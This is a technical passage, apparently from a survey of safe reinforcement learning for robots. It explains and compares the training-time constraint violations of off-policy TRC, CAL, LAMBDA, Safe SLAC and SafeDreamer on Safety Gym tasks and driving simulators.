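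$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi') \;\le\; \delta + \frac{D}{2} - \sqrt{D\left(\delta + \frac{D}{4}\right)}, \qquad D = D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$$

When the buffer matches the current policy, $D$ is 0 and the update can use the full allowance δ, which is 0.001. When $D$ equals δ, the update can use 38% of the allowance, and when $D$ is ten times δ, it can use about 8%. If a robot's behaviour has changed quickly, its policy updates must therefore stay small until newer data replace the old. The buffer holds 50,000 or 100,000 steps, depending on the task, and the policy updates after every 1,000 new steps.

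Each off-policy TRC update solves a small optimisation problem to find the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that lie inside the trust region and whose estimated CVaR is within the limit. If no such policy exists, the update only reduces CVaR. Kim and Oh avoided using a Lagrange multiplier that builds up over training because many early violations can push it so high that a robot stops doing anything. The practical algorithm leaves the error term out of the safety constraint, replaces the largest difference over all states with an average, and solves a simplified version of the optimisation problem, so the proof does not guarantee that a real run stays within the limit.

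### Total violations and the Jackal robot

Kim and Oh counted total violations during training, which few studies of this kind do. They counted a violation at each step where a graded cost reached at least 0.5, which in the navigation tasks means the robot is within 0.2 m of an obstacle. The off-policy trust-region methods had the lowest totals across two locomotion tasks, three Safety Gym tasks and a simulated wheeled robot. WCSAC learned not to move on two of the tasks, though other groups have trained it successfully on other tasks.

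The most useful result comes from the Point robot, where Kim and Oh changed the amount of stored data in each update and nothing else:

| Stored steps per update | Total violations in training | Final violations per step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 85,211 | 0.0024 | 17.1 |
| 5,000 | 45,238 | 0.0007 | 14.6 |
| 10,000 | 27,951 | 0.0007 | 14.6 |

Using five times as much stored data per update reduced total violations by two thirds and return by 15%. The policies in the last two rows ended up equally safe, but one run had 38% fewer violations during training. Kim and Oh explain that a larger batch gives a more accurate direction for each update, so the robot reduces its cost sooner. They also tested a version that treated stored data as if the current policy had gathered it, and it had more violations. In these experiments, reusing data lowered total violations only when the method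 corrected for the data having come from older policies.

The physical robot was a Jackal, a small wheeled vehicle made by Clearpath that detects obstacles with a laser scanner. Kim and Oh trained its policy entirely in simulation, then had the real robot drive to a series of goals among boxes without further learning. Over ten episodes, off-policy TRC had no violations and no failures. Its on-policy predecessor had none either, while constrained policy optimization had a failure. The test shows that the finished policy transferred to hardware, but it gives no evidence about violations while learning on hardware or about the benefit of replay. Ten episodes without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in four.

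### The price of caution

Every correction that raises estimated cost also rules out some safe behaviour. A route with a true cost of 22 and a standard deviation of 8 between critics has an upper bound of 26 at $k$ = 0.5, so CAL treats it as over budget. If that route is the only good way to do the task, the robot will learn it late or not at all. The critics disagree most about places the robot has seldom visited, and the penalty for disagreement keeps the robot away from those places, so the caution can persist. CAL depends on the policy exploring gradually outward from familiar places, and Wu and colleagues found that too strong a quadratic penalty slows this exploration considerably.

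Slower learning can cancel the benefit of a lower violation rate. If a correction lowers the rate from 0.05 to 0.03, total violations still fall unless training takes more than 1.67 times as many steps. In CAL's simulated experiments, larger values of $k$ generally reduced training cost, and only excessive ones noticeably reduced reward, which suggests that moderate caution does not slow learning enough to cancel the benefit.

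On a physical robot, computing time could be the deciding factor. Making 20 updates per step already slowed SAC's control of the HoneyBadger, and CAL makes the same number on most tasks while training four to six cost critics. Fewer updates could keep the robot responsive, but it would then learn less from each step and would probably need more steps.

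## LAMBDA: constrained learning inside a Bayesian world model

CAL learns more from each real step by repeating its updates on stored transitions, but it can only replay what the robot has already done. A learner with a world model can also practise on situations the robot never reached. LAMBDA (Lagrangian model-based agent), developed by As and colleagues, uses this idea. In simulation, it learned Safety Gym tasks from camera images.

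In each round of training, the robot collects data with its current policy. The learner then fits the world model to the stored data and improves the policy using rollouts simulated by the model.

### Remembering what the camera no longer shows

Safety Gym normally gives a robot lidar-like readings, which show how near each kind of object is in every direction. LAMBDA instead receives 64-by-64-pixel images from the robot's own viewpoint. The world model needs a memory because a hazard leaves the image when the robot turns away, and a policy that reacted only to the latest image could back into it.

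LAMBDA uses a *recurrent state-space model*, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2019). A recurrent network feeds its own previous state back in at every step. Here the state has two parts. The first, $h_t$, is a running summary of everything seen and done so far. The second, $z_t$, is random, and covers whatever the summary cannot determine:

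$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t) \;\text{ or }\; z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$$

The distribution $p$ is the model's guess before the next image arrives, and $q$ is its estimate once it has the image $o_t$. Further networks predict the image, the reward and the cost from the two parts of the state. In outline, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q \sum_t \Bigl[\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t) - D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(q \,\|\, p\bigr)\Bigr]$$

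The first three terms reward a state from which the model can recover what happened. The last term penalizes surprise. Suppose the robot turns a corner and finds a pillar. If the model had given the pillar a 50% chance, the penalty is ln(1/0.5) = 0.69, and if it had given 90%, 0.11. Training moves the prediction made without the camera image towards the estimate made with it. Imagined rollouts have no images, so the model has to rely on these predictions.

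Predicting the cost is a small part of the world model's training. Each step has one cost but an image of 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels in three colours), so most of the training signal concerns how the scene looks. Unsafe steps are also rare. If 3% of steps are unsafe, a predictor that labels every step safe is right 97% of the time. A world model can therefore produce realistic images and still be poor at recognising unsafe steps, and the policy learns about danger only from the predicted cost.

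### Fifteen steps at a time

Each imagined rollout starts from a state the model inferred from replayed images. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state, reward and cost, and this repeats for 15 steps. A batch of 1,000 starting states yields 15,000 imagined steps, and the learner can generate a new batch after every update.

The rollouts are short because prediction errors build up. If the predicted position drifts by 2 cm per step in the same direction, it is off by 30 cm after 15 steps, which a robot might tolerate. After a full episode of 1,000 steps, it would be off by 20 metres.

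A hazard 40 steps away lies beyond a 15-step rollout, so the learner also trains a reward critic and a cost critic to estimate what comes afterwards. The value of an imagined state blends the two sources:

$$V_t = r_t + \gamma\bigl[(1-\kappa)\,v(s_{t+1}) + \kappa\,V_{t+1}\bigr]$$

Here $v$ is the critic's estimate and $s$ is the full state, made up of $h$ and $z$. At the end of the rollout, $V$ equals $v$. With κ = 0, $V$ relies on the critic after one step, and with κ = 1 it relies on the world model for the whole rollout. Replacing $r$ with $c$ gives the version for cost. The cost critic is the same kind of function that SAC-Lagrangian uses, but it learns from predicted costs, so if the world model fails to predict a hazard, the critic's estimates will be wrong too.

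LAMBDA improves the policy by backpropagating gradients through the rollout. Every step in the model is differentiable, so the algorithm can compute how a slightly sharper turn now would change the predicted cost ten steps later. SAC gets a similar gradient from its critic, but only with respect to the immediate action.

### Sampling five models

Many different models can fit limited data about equally well. Their predictions are similar for places the robot has visited often and differ elsewhere. A *Bayesian* world model represents this range as a probability distribution over the network's weights given the data (the *posterior*). Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for a large network, so LAMBDA approximates it with SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian), a technique from *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox and colleagues, 2019).

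SWAG exploits the fact that gradient descent with a fairly large step size never quite settles. The weights keep wandering around a region where the network fits well. SWAG records the average position $\bar\theta$ and the spread of the weights along the way, then draws new sets of weights from a bell curve with that centre and spread. In the simplest form, with a separate spread σ for each weight and random noise ε,

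$$\theta_j = \bar\theta + \sigma \odot \varepsilon_j, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where ⊙ means that each weight's noise is multiplied by its own spread. LAMBDA draws five such models. This is much cheaper than training five networks, because there is only one training run. The price is diversity. All five samples come from the neighbourhood of a single solution, whereas networks with separate random starts can reach quite different ones. If training has led the weights to a region where the model confuses a vase with a floor marking, all five samples may share the confusion, and their agreement will look like knowledge.

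According to the slides for the 2022 conference talk by As and colleagues, LAMBDA samples a model, samples trajectories from it, evaluates them, and repeats these steps before forming the optimistic and pessimistic evaluations. It does this separately for reward and cost, keeping the highest of the five values in each case.

### Why the highest estimate is hopeful about reward and cautious about cost

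LAMBDA plans using the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate from its five models. This makes it optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a familiar route or through a gap that it has seldom used. The five models make the following predictions, which are invented:

| Prediction | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Average | Highest |
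|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar route, return | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10.6 | 11 |
| Familiar route, cost | 19 | 21 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 20.4 | 22 |
| Gap, return | 9 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| Gap, cost | 14 | 18 | 22 | 31 | 20 | 21 | 31 |

On average, the two routes look nearly the same, and both meet the cost budget of 25. But the gap's highest predicted return is clearly better than the other route's (13 against 11), which gives the robot a reason to explore it, while its highest predicted cost is 31, which is over budget. The return of 13 comes from model 5 and the cost of 31 from model 4, so no single model predicts both.

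The multiplier λ determines whether optimism about reward outweighs pessimism about cost. With the highest values, the gap scores 13 − 31λ and the familiar route 11 − 22λ, so the robot chooses the gap only when λ is below 0.22. With the averages, it would choose the gap until λ reached 0.67. LAMBDA therefore favors unfamiliar places more strongly than an averaging learner when safety is not a concern, but stops choosing them at a lower λ.

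LAMBDA updates the policy and the multiplier using the augmented Lagrangian, which weights cost by $\lambda_k + \mu(J_C - d)$. With $\lambda_k$ = 0.2 and μ = 0.02, the highest cost estimate for the gap, 6 above the limit, gives a weight of 0.2 + 0.02 × 6 = 0.32, so the robot takes the familiar route. The average estimate, 4 below the limit, would give 0.2 − 0.02 × 4 = 0.12, and the robot would take the gap. These figures ignore discounting and the other states in the batch. If the robot passes through the gap a few times and incurs a cost of about 20, the models' estimates will converge, the highest will fall below the limit of 25, and the robot will be able to use the gap.

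Worst-case soft actor-critic does not account for how little data its critic was trained on. The disagreement between LAMBDA's models comes partly from a lack of data, so it shrinks as experience accumulates. Some of the disagreement is still due to chance, because the models are stochastic and their sampled trajectories vary.

LAMBDA's rule also resembles CAL's upper confidence bound. The highest of five estimates drawn from a normal distribution lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so using it is roughly the same as using CAL's bound with $k$ = 1.16. Taking the highest estimate also reduces the selection error that CAL is meant to correct, because all five models must predict a low cost for an action before the actor favours it.

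A policy trained on the most optimistic of five reward predictions will sometimes pursue a reward that doesn't exist. In a simulator this only wastes an episode, but on hardware it sends the robot into unfamiliar situations where only the cost estimate guards against harm.

### The six Safety Gym tasks

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on the SG6 tasks, with the usual budget of 25 and five random seeds per task. They trained it for 1 million steps on three tasks, including PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, and for 2 million on the other three. The baselines were PPO-Lagrangian, the closely related TRPO-Lagrangian, and constrained policy optimization. The learning curves show the baselines as reference lines, taken from runs of 10 million steps, or 100 million for the four-legged Doggo.

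As and colleagues report a five- to tenfold gain in sample efficiency and claim state-of-the-art results on constraint violation. The gain matters in practice because, at the Minitaur's pace of 50 decisions a second, 1 million steps take about five and a half hours of continuous movement, while 10 million take more than two days.

LAMBDA failed on PointPush1, in which the robot has to push a box to a goal, probably because of the camera view. When the robot is directly behind the box, the box fills most of the image and can hide both the goal and the hazards beyond it. The recurrent memory can't retain information that the camera has never captured. A real robot carrying a load in front of its camera would have the same problem. The failure also affects how to interpret the safety figures. A robot that hasn't learned to push the box may not enter the areas where pushing would take it, so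 few safety violations on this task wouldn't show that LAMBDA had learned to avoid hazards.

As and colleagues tested the sampling rule with an ablation (an experiment that removes part of a method to see what it contributes). They replaced the highest of the five estimates with their average, which makes the learner "greedy", meaning it acts on its best guess and ignores its uncertainty. LAMBDA found safer policies than the greedy version on most of the tasks. The greedy version lacks both optimism about reward and pessimism about cost, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Pessimism is the obvious explanation for the safety, but optimism may help too, because collecting data sooner makes the cost predictions more accurate. A further variant dropped the cost term from the policy's objective to measure how much the constraint reduces return.

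### Total violations on PointGoal1

On PointGoal1, LAMBDA's violation rate was 0.034. Over 1 million steps, that comes to 34,000 unsafe steps.

The rate is above the 0.025 that would match the budget, so training episodes averaged 34 unsafe steps instead of the 25 the constraint allows. Early training could account for all of the excess. For instance, 250 episodes with 61 unsafe steps each, followed by 750 with exactly 25, also add up to 34,000. A run like this would end with a safe policy and pass the benchmark's main test, although almost half of its violations happened in the first quarter of training.

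PPO-Lagrangian's rate has to be calculated from normalised scores, which are fractions of unconstrained PPO's results. Dividing LAMBDA's raw rate by its normalised rate gives PPO's rate, and multiplying that by PPO-Lagrangian's normalised rate gives about 0.0295. At that rate, about 295,000 of 10 million steps would be unsafe, nearly nine times LAMBDA's total.

So LAMBDA was slightly less safe per step on this task. It was also less safe on average across all six tasks, with a normalised rate of 0.466 against 0.407 for PPO-Lagrangian, or 14% more cost per step. If the baseline rates describe the long runs, LAMBDA's lower total cost comes entirely from stopping sooner. At these average rates, its total would match PPO-Lagrangian's if it needed 87% as many steps, and it used only 2% to 20% as many. The average is only a rough guide to totals, because it gives every task equal weight, however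 much cost the task involves.

### When were the baseline rates recorded?

The figure of 295,000 assumes that PPO-Lagrangian's rate covers a run of 10 million steps. The paper by As and colleagues is ambiguous on this point. Its reference lines for the baselines come from the long runs, but according to its description of the experiments, the results for all methods were recorded at 1 or 2 million steps.

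Several clues favour the shorter runs. The results chart in the conference slides is labelled "Same amount of training". The Doggo scores also fit shorter runs. Dividing LAMBDA's raw return on DoggoGoal1 by its normalised return gives unconstrained PPO a return of only about 1.1, which looks like a robot that has barely begun to walk. In the original benchmark by Ray and colleagues, unconstrained learners earned high returns with the Doggo after 100 million steps, on a plot whose scale runs to 50. OpenAI's own reference scores for normalising come from the runs of 10 million and 100 million steps, so they cannot be the source of the 1.1.

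The averages for PPO-Lagrangian on the same six tasks don't match either:

| PPO-Lagrangian, six-task average (unconstrained PPO = 1) | Return | Violation of the budget by the final policy | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues, after 10 or 100 million steps | 0.38 | 0.056 | 0.323 |
| As and colleagues | −0.011 | 0.082 | 0.407 |

A return of about zero means that PPO-Lagrangian had learned nothing useful, as one would expect from an on-policy method after 1 or 2 million steps. Differences in set-up could explain part of the gap, but the early recording time is probably the right explanation because it accounts for all of it.

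The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the first million steps. If the rate of 0.0295 covers 1 million steps, PPO-Lagrangian had 29,500 unsafe steps by then, against 34,000 for LAMBDA. If it covers 10 million, the total after the first million can't be calculated from the average. For example, a policy with a rate of 0.07 for the first million steps and exactly on budget for the other nine million would also average 0.0295, but it would have 70,000 unsafe steps after the first million, about twice as many as LAMBDA.

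The total for a full run depends much less on the reading:

| PointGoal1, unsafe steps | After 1 million steps | After 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | 34,000 | not run |
| PPO-Lagrangian, if its rate covers 10 million steps | cannot be inferred | 295,000 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, if its rate covers 1 million steps | 29,500 | about 254,500, if on budget from then on |

The last figure is an estimate that adds nine million steps, at a violation rate of 0.025, to 29,500. Even a much safer PPO-Lagrangian would end up with more violations than LAMBDA. To stay below 34,000, it could take only 4,500 more unsafe steps over the remaining 9,000 episodes, or one every two episodes. Its constraint allows 25 per episode, so training would not push it to that lower rate.

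A fair comparison would stop each method when it reaches the same return. On the likelier reading, the short run of PPO-Lagrangian had slightly fewer violations than LAMBDA but hadn't learned the tasks, so its lower total is of little use to someone who needs a working robot. The long run may not match LAMBDA's return either, given the return of only 0.38 in the table above. PPO-Lagrangian may never match LAMBDA, however long it trains, in which case there is no finite total of violations to compare.

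The Doggo score also makes LAMBDA's average return a less reliable guide than its per-task results. With a reference return of 1.1, a return of 11 becomes a normalised score of 10, so one task can dominate an average over six.

### Is the imagination necessary?

Some of LAMBDA's speed may come from its compact description of the camera images, and some from the imagined rollouts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) helps separate the two. Its algorithm, Safe SLAC, also learns a model that compresses images into a state with a random part, but doesn't use the model to generate experience. The actor and critics learn from replayed real transitions, as in SAC-Lagrangian, with the compressed state in place of the image. Safe SLAC also doesn't sample from a posterior, so each update takes less computation.

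The comparison used the same six tasks and the same cost budget. On PointGoal2, a crowded version of the goal task, Safe SLAC kept improving while LAMBDA's return levelled off. The proposed explanation is that LAMBDA is more pessimistic and leaves part of its cost budget unused. That would fit LAMBDA's use of the highest of five cost estimates. If the true cost is 20 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 5, the highest will average about 26, and the policy will avoid behaviour that is allowed. The difference in training length also matters, since LAMBDA stopped at 1 million steps on this task and one version of Safe SLAC ran for 2 million.

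Safe SLAC was not reliably better. It was unsafe on DoggoGoal1 with its standard settings and needed a different learning rate there. That is a serious drawback on hardware, where finding the right learning rate means more training runs and more violations. Unused budget is a benefit to a robot's owner anyway. A policy that takes 15 of its 25 allowed unsafe steps per episode loses some return but avoids ten chances of damage.

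Another method that learns from camera images had fewer violations during training than LAMBDA. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) compared its method with LAMBDA and Safe SLAC on the six tasks, measuring the trained policy's cost and the violation rate. The method aims to keep each individual state safe instead of limiting the total cost over an episode, and its cost fell faster than either rival's on every task. Like As and colleagues, the paper reports the violation rate relative to PPO, so readers have to work out the number of violations themselves. The SafeDreamer researchers also reran LAMBDA, providing a separate check on its performance.

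### Safety while the model is still learning

As et al. acknowledge that LAMBDA leaves open how to satisfy the constraints throughout learning, not only at the end, and the 34,000 unsafe steps on PointGoal1 confirm this limitation.

Much of the difficulty is that the world model has to learn about hazards from real examples. At the start its training data contains none, so none of the five sampled models can predict them, and their predictions won't necessarily differ where the hazards are. Pessimism about cost helps only once at least one model has learned enough to predict a high cost. Until then, the robot explores with a cost estimate that is little better than none, and optimism about reward encourages it to try new things.

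Hazards are easy to learn in Safety Gym. The hazard circles all look alike, and a robot can drive through them hundreds of times without harm, so a few early episodes supply plenty of examples. On a real robot, the equivalent examples are collisions and falls, which take time to recover from and may require repairs. An owner would want the model to learn from five of them, and the LAMBDA experiments don't show that it could.

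One remedy As and colleagues propose is to build in prior knowledge of which states are costly. An engineer can often write this down, as Ha and colleagues did for the Minitaur, whose tilt limits are a formula in two angles. With the cost function given, the world model would only have to predict how the robot moves, and the formula could identify a dangerous tilt even if the robot had never fallen. This is harder with a camera, because the formula would need the positions of obstacles, which the robot has to infer from the image.

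All of LAMBDA's tests took place in simulation, where the camera images have no motion blur, glare or dirt on the lens, and the lighting doesn't change. A world model trained on real images has to use part of its capacity to model these effects, and would probably need more steps to become equally accurate. How many more is unknown, so the 90% reduction in steps on PointGoal1 may not hold on real robots.

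LAMBDA's first author addressed safety during learning in later work. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) keeps the Bayesian world model but aims for policies that stay safe while the robot is learning. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) goes further and tests its method, SOOPER, on a physical robot.

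## SafeDreamer: planning and learning with near-zero cost

A budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode is workable in Safety Gym, but few owners would accept 25 collisions per episode from a physical robot. SafeDreamer, by Huang and colleagues, aims for a cost close to zero. They observe that Lagrangian methods with such a small budget often exceed it or meet it without completing the task. The robots start each episode in a safe place and can avoid all cost by standing still, so the difficulty is staying within the budget while earning reward.

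Like LAMBDA, SafeDreamer learns from camera images with a recurrent world model. LAMBDA uses its model only to train a policy, but two of SafeDreamer's three versions also use theirs while the robot is operating, to check planned actions before carrying them out.

### What SafeDreamer adds to DreamerV3

Huang and colleagues built SafeDreamer on DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent that Hafner and colleagues released in 2023. DreamerV3 trains its policy on imagined rollouts without accounting for cost. SafeDreamer adds a cost critic and a cost predictor, which estimates the cost of each imagined state.

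The cost predictor has few unsafe steps to learn from, and Huang and colleagues found that cost tended to fall faster when they gave these steps more weight in training. When they stopped training the world model to reconstruct camera images, the robot's cost did not fall at all. Enlarging the random part of the model's state reduced cost further. A model that represents the scene in more detail apparently detects danger better.

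The cost critic predicts values that are usually zero and occasionally very large. To keep a few very unsafe episodes from dominating its training, it learns a compressed cost, $\ln(1 + C)$, which turns a cost of 1 into 0.69 and a cost of 100 into 4.6. It also predicts probabilities over a set of fixed values instead of a single number. If two neighbouring values are 0 and 1, a target of 0.3 becomes a 70% probability on 0 and 30% on 1.

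### One planning decision

The simplest version is online safety-reward planning, or OSRP. For each decision, it draws 500 random action sequences of 15 steps and runs them through the world model. It then scales the predicted cost up to a whole episode of 1,000 steps. Ignoring discounting, this is

$$\hat{J}_C = \frac{1000}{15} \sum_{t=1}^{15} \hat{c}_t$$

where $\hat{c}_t$ is the predicted cost at step $t$. A sequence counts as safe if $\hat{J}_C$ is less than 2, the budget on image tasks. A single step that the model is sure is unsafe gives 66.7, so one such step is enough to rule out a sequence.

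Suppose a robot is facing a hazard with its goal on the other side, and the planner has only five candidates. The predictions are invented:

| Action sequence | Predicted return | Predicted cost over 15 steps | Scaled to 1,000 steps | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the hazard | 3.0 | 4 | 267 | no |
| Clip the edge | 2.6 | 0.15 | 10 | no |
| Narrow detour | 2.2 | 0.027 | 1.8 | yes |
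| Wide detour | 1.7 | 0.006 | 0.4 | yes |
| Stand still | 0 | 0.003 | 0.2 | yes |

If the planner needs at least two safe sequences, it has enough, so it ranks the safe ones by return. It keeps the best two, the detours, and fits a bell curve to their actions at each step. It samples the next batch from those curves, so the batch contains many variations on a detour. After six rounds, the robot carries out the first action of a sequence drawn from the final curves, and the planner starts again.

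When too few sequences are safe, the planner ranks all of them by cost and ignores the reward. A robot already inside a hazard will therefore head for the quickest way out.

### Danger beyond the fifteenth step

OSRP's filter covers only 15 steps, so it would miss a crowded corner 20 steps along the narrow detour. The second version, OSRP-Lag, keeps the filter but ranks the safe sequences by return minus λ times a long-term cost estimate that includes the cost critic's prediction. Suppose this estimate is 8 for the narrow detour and 1 for the wide one. With λ = 0.1, the narrow detour scores 2.2 − 0.8 = 1.4 and the wide one 1.7 − 0.1 = 1.6, so the planner ranks the wide detour higher.

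OSRP-Lag sets the multiplier λ with the PID rule, using the cost of real episodes, and caps it at 0.1. The proportional gain is also 0.1, so a single unsafe step over the budget is enough to push λ to its cap, and λ probably works much like a switch. The cap keeps the penalty from outweighing the reward, and the filter still removes sequences that soon lead to danger.

The third version, BSRP-Lag (background safety-reward planning), trains a policy on imagined rollouts with an augmented Lagrangian, as LAMBDA does, and does no searching while the robot operates. It uses a single world model, so it lacks the pessimistic estimates LAMBDA makes where its five sampled models disagree.

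The versions have different strengths. On PointButton1, OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag, probably because it can replan as the obstacles move. On PointPush1, the robot does best by wedging its head into a gap in the box and pushing. BSRP-Lag learned this technique, but the two planning versions had trouble finding it among a limited number of random sequences. On PointGoal2, which has more obstacles, the cost critic made OSRP-Lag more cautious than OSRP.

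### Why the budget is 2 and not 0

Huang and colleagues found that a cost budget of 2 led to nearly zero cost on all their image tasks, because it leaves room for small errors in the learned cost predictor. The predictor rarely outputs exactly zero. On an empty floor it may predict 0.001 per step, which adds up to 1 over an episode. With a budget of 0, no action sequence would ever count as safe, and the planner would only ever minimise cost.

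A budget of 2 allows an average predicted cost of 0.002 per step, so a predictor that is too high by 0.003 at every step would block every sequence. The same error would use up only 12% of a budget of 25. A robot with every sequence blocked may stand still and gather little of the data that could correct the predictor.

Underestimating cost is more dangerous than overestimating it, but the error has to be larger to matter. Suppose a sequence spends five steps inside a hazard, where the true cost is 1 per step. It passes the filter only if the model predicts a cost of less than 0.006 for each of those steps. The filter would still reject the sequence if the model were uncertain whether the hazard was there, but would accept it if the model no longer represented the hazard, perhaps because another object was hiding it.

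Searching 3,000 sequences per decision makes such misses more likely, just as an actor tends to pick actions whose cost its critic has underestimated. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tendency and concludes that a world model's accuracy isn't enough to establish that a robot using it is safe.

BSRP-Lag has no filter, but a zero budget can make its Lagrange multiplier, λ, keep rising. This happens if the predicted cost is always slightly positive, because the policy then always appears to be over budget. BSRP-Lag still worked with a zero budget on some tasks, but it needed more data. In separate tests, lower budgets brought the cost closer to zero and tended to reduce the reward.

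For tasks with lidar-like readings instead of images, Huang and colleagues set the budget to zero and calculate the cost from the readings that the world model predicts, rather than using the cost predictor. This removes one source of error, but it requires a formula that calculates cost from the robot's sensor readings.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* by Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) replaces the fixed limit with one that changes during training. Their tests show that a fixed limit causes problems whether or not the estimate includes the cost critic. With the critic, the estimate is high early in training because the policy is still unsafe, so few sequences pass and the robot hardly learns until the estimate drops. If the estimate covers only the next few steps, the limit has to be tiny to keep the robot safe, which lowers the reward.

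Their algorithm, SPOWL, also trains a safe policy and runs it in the world model. A planned sequence passes if its return is at least the average for the policy's own sequences and its cost is no higher than their average. If the policy's sequences have an average cost of 12 early in training, a plan with a cost of 10 passes, and the limit tightens as the policy improves. The robot then carries out the plan only if the critics rate its first action at least as highly as the policy's action on both reward and cost. Overpredicting by the same amount for every sequence no longer matters, because it raises both sides of the comparison equally. However, a poor policy sets a lax limit, and Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations may occur early in training.

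### Results after 2 million steps

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five image tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, with five training runs per task. After 2 million steps, BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA and similar model-based methods, with 94.3% less cost. A reduction of that size would cut an average of 20 unsafe steps per episode to about 1. The measurement comes from ten test episodes per policy with the networks fixed, so it describes the finished policies.

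A separate group, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), found similar costs with even less training. In *FOSP*, they trained the planning version for 500,000 steps on five image tasks, and it had an average cost of 1.8 and an average return of 12.9. PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 27.7 and a return of 7.5 after 10 million steps. It presumably had the usual cost budget of 25, which would partly explain its higher cost.

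Huang and colleagues also tried SafeDreamer on three driving tasks:

| Task | What counts as a cost of 1 | Method | Cost per episode | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | a step with a skidding wheel | SafeDreamer | 0.04 | return 763.1 |
| | | DreamerV3 | 580.1 | return 775.1 |
| FormulaOne | a step in contact with a barrier or fence | SafeDreamer | 0.43 | return 25.3 |
| | | DreamerV3 | 56.36 | return 32.2 |
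| MetaDrive | a step with a collision or off the road | SafeDreamer | 2.2 | arrives in 100% of tests |
| | | PPO with a cost penalty | 14.1 | arrives in 72% of tests |

In Car-Racing, SafeDreamer eliminated nearly all the skidding within 200,000 steps, and its return was less than 2% below DreamerV3's. On FormulaOne, a racetrack seen from the driver's position, its return was 21% lower. DreamerV3 isn't trained to avoid cost, so these comparisons show the value of having a constraint, but not that SafeDreamer's constraint is better than another method's.

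In the MetaDrive traffic simulator, the car learned to wait for dense traffic to thin out before driving on. It trained for 4 million steps on the same road used for testing, with other vehicles in random positions. Its cost of 2.2 per episode is low for a benchmark but would be alarming on a public road.

### Rivals with a budget cut from 25 to 2

The 94.3% figure depends on how well Huang and colleagues ran the other methods. They reran LAMBDA and Safe SLAC with a budget of 2 instead of the usual 25. This is fairer than comparing SafeDreamer with published results, since a method with a budget of 25 is not trained to go much lower. They also gave every method the same front and rear camera views.

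Safe SLAC learns from replayed data rather than imagined rollouts, and it needs a warm-up of 60,000 environment steps before it can begin to improve. In the rerun, its cost fell and then leveled off, which Huang and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in its world model.

SafeDreamer was compared with MBPPO-Lagrangian (Jayant and Bhatnagar, 2022) on the tasks with lidar-like readings. MBPPO-Lagrangian trains eight networks to predict what happens next and runs PPO-Lagrangian on the data they generate. PPO needs fresh data for each new policy, and the networks can generate it without running the robot. However, the method doesn't work from images, and in these tests its reward stopped increasing once its cost was fairly low.

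A smaller budget may also put the other methods at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues chose 2 because it worked well for SafeDreamer, while the other methods kept most of the settings that their designers had chosen for a budget of 25. When Latyshev and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian with both budgets, the policy with a budget of 2 had a higher cost on PointPush1 (33.5) than the one with a budget of 25 (24.2). The same happened on PointGoal2 and PointButton1.

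LAMBDA also builds on the original Dreamer from 2019, so some of SafeDreamer's advantage could come from the general improvements in DreamerV3. The comparison did not include a version of LAMBDA built on DreamerV3, which would show whether they do contribute. The near-zero costs are still convincing, especially since Cao and colleagues found similar ones. The percentage is a less reliable measure of how much SafeDreamer's approach to safety improves on LAMBDA's.

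### Cost while SafeDreamer is learning

Huang and colleagues say their algorithms behave safely from the start of training, but they don't report the violation rate in their text or tables.

Latyshev and colleagues do give figures. They trained SafeDreamer and several other methods for 5 million steps on tasks with lidar-like readings. Multiplying their violation rates by the number of steps gives the totals below, with each unit of cost counted as one unsafe step:

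| Task | SafeDreamer: return | Final cost | Total in training | PPO-Lagrangian (budget 25): return | Final cost | Total in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 80,000 | 14.5 | 19.7 | 180,500 |
| PointGoal2 | 5.2 | 0 | 110,500 | 2.0 | 33.7 | 285,000 |
| PointPush1 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 35,500 | 4.4 | 24.2 | 138,000 |
| PointButton1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 79,500 | 3.7 | 33.6 | 196,000 |
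| CarGoal1 | 6.6 | 0 | 63,500 | 18.4 | 30.5 | 172,500 |

SafeDreamer had less than half as many violations as PPO-Lagrangian on every task. Both methods trained for the same number of steps, so the difference comes from a lower violation rate. Part of the difference is due to SafeDreamer's smaller budget. When PPO-Lagrangian also had a budget of 2, its total on PointGoal1 fell to 111,000. SafeDreamer still had 28% to 60% fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian with that budget on these five tasks.

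The table also shows that a method can reach a final cost of zero after many unsafe training steps. On CarGoal1, SafeDreamer ended with a safe policy after 63,500 unsafe steps, an average of nearly 13 per episode. Those steps must have come before the policy became safe, so stopping the run earlier would have avoided few of them. The total number of unsafe steps depends mainly on how quickly a method reaches zero cost, since training after that point adds very few.

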